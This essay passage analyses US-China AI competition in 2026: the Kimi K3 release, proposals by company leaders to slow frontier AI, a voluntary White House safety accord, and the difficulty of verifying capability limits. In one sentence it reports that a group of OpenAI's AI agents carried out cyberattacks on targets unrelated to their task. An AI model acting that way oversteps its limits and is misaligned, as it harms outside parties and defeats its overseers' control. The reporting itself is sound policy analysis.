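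Competition among American companies is the explanation with the most direct support. It predicts that they respond to one another's releases, name one another as rivals and would keep competing if every Chinese company closed. Gan shows how strong this effect could be in a model with three AI companies and no foreign rival. The companies refuse to delay another month even though doing so would reduce the cumulative hazard, his measure of the danger, by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the harm they might do one another would explain the refusal only if the reduction were below about 0.0075, so competition for the prize must account for the rest. The model doesn't measure real companies, but it shows that a race of this kind can happen without a Chinese participant.

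American companies need the same chips to beat China as to beat one another, so the two goals are hard to separate. Competition with China gives them some reason to share research or accept a common plan. In 2025, however, they kept their best methods secret, as companies competing with one another have reason to do.

### Kimi K3 as a second case

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is a cleaner test of how rivals respond to news about position, because its prices were close to American ones and so its release brought little news about cost. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks, and that this surprised many in Washington. But Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, and broader tests put K3 four to five months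 behind.

American companies released new models quickly. A few days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the Artificial Analysis index, and Google released several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers hold back finished models until a rival advances, but says no public evidence confirms it. K3 had been third on the index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

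American companies were releasing models so often that some were bound to follow K3 even if no company was responding to it. Anthropic alone had released two important models in the seven weeks before K3. If four companies each release a notable model about once a month, at random times, the chance that at least one does so in any ten-day period is about 74 per cent. To show that K3 sped up a release, researchers would need the date the company had planned, as they have for OpenAI's o3-mini.

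In Washington, the main dispute after R1 was over chips. After K3, according to Chow, officials and analysts were asking how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The No Adversarial AI Act would have answered part of this by barring federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI developed in rival countries. It had been before Congress since June 2025 and had not passed by August 2026.

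On 24 July, eight days after K3's release, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Taboga, most American AI developers signed the letter, which warned of the drawbacks of blanket bans on Chinese models. Such bans would deny Western companies cheap models, reduce the pressure on American suppliers and perhaps slow the spread of AI.

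The letter fits poorly with the prediction that leaders will try to hinder a rival that is catching up. The signatories' other interests explain it better. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whoever made it, and several American developers release open weights themselves. A rule against Chinese models might also have led to limits on American ones.

Later in 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and two House chairmen published their report on Chinese models. All three came at least six weeks after K3, and work on the data-centre rule and the House investigation had begun earlier. The response therefore largely followed the same pattern as after R1, with quick statements, slower measures and arguments that most participants had made before. Neither release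 was followed by a sudden increase in effort that could only be due to it.

### The proposals to slow down

By September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies were publicly discussing restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. His plan had three steps:

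- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the other supporters. They also describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

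The timing fits Fudenberg and Koh's model reasonably well. In the model, whether evenly matched rivals can hold back depends on the size of the danger. Chinese and American AI models had been close since before R1, but near-parity alone did not produce restraint. Governments were moving away from safety in early 2025, and company leaders proposed restraint only when they thought the danger had grown.

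A less flattering explanation is that a company in first place gains if everybody slows down and keeps their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. Karpf agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The step Anthropic committed to taking alone in September was to use outside evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

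Amodei's proposal also depends on the gap between the United States and China. He thought that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After a year the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months for safety work, but the Chinese have caught up. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain no more time, because a leader slowing down alone can gain only as much time as its lead before a rival catches up. Most recent estimates put the American lead at four to eight months, so the United States could not gain a year or two alone without losing it.

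If Chinese developers depended on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Anthropic believes some of them do. If they don't, Amodei needs China either to agree to slow down or to be unable to keep up, which explains why he wants to negotiate and keep the export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated both aims in November and ruled out a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

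These aims conflict. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can pause, let its rival catch up and then pace together with it. Amodei asks China to cooperate while it stays behind and short of chips. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for a cold war over AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, was more sympathetic and agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued. But he thought Amodei had asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If it would not, the United States could safely slow down further.

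The two governments have agreed on very little so far. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help after an accident, but it doesn't show either side how advanced the other's AI models are, and restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on that knowledge. Their model also requires both sides to fear a disaster that would hurt them both, and it is unclear whether the two governments share that fear. ABC News reported that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that month about hostile forces using AI against China and about hacking with American models, but fear of a rival's AI is a reason to race rather than to hold back.

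At home, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also backed more data centres, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

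Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to about 54 per cent, while slowing them all with a common limit on research would cut it to 4 per cent.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, went further than the accord. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a limit would apply to the leading company first. A Chinese company a few months behind would then reach the same level, so American companies that agreed only among themselves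 would lose their lead if they had to wait long for safeguards.

The limits also require a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If a company can hide progress from the agreed measure, its rivals can't tell whether it is keeping to the limit, and hidden progress makes restraint break down in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Checking would be even harder between the United States and China, because neither government has agreed to let the other's evaluators inside its companies.
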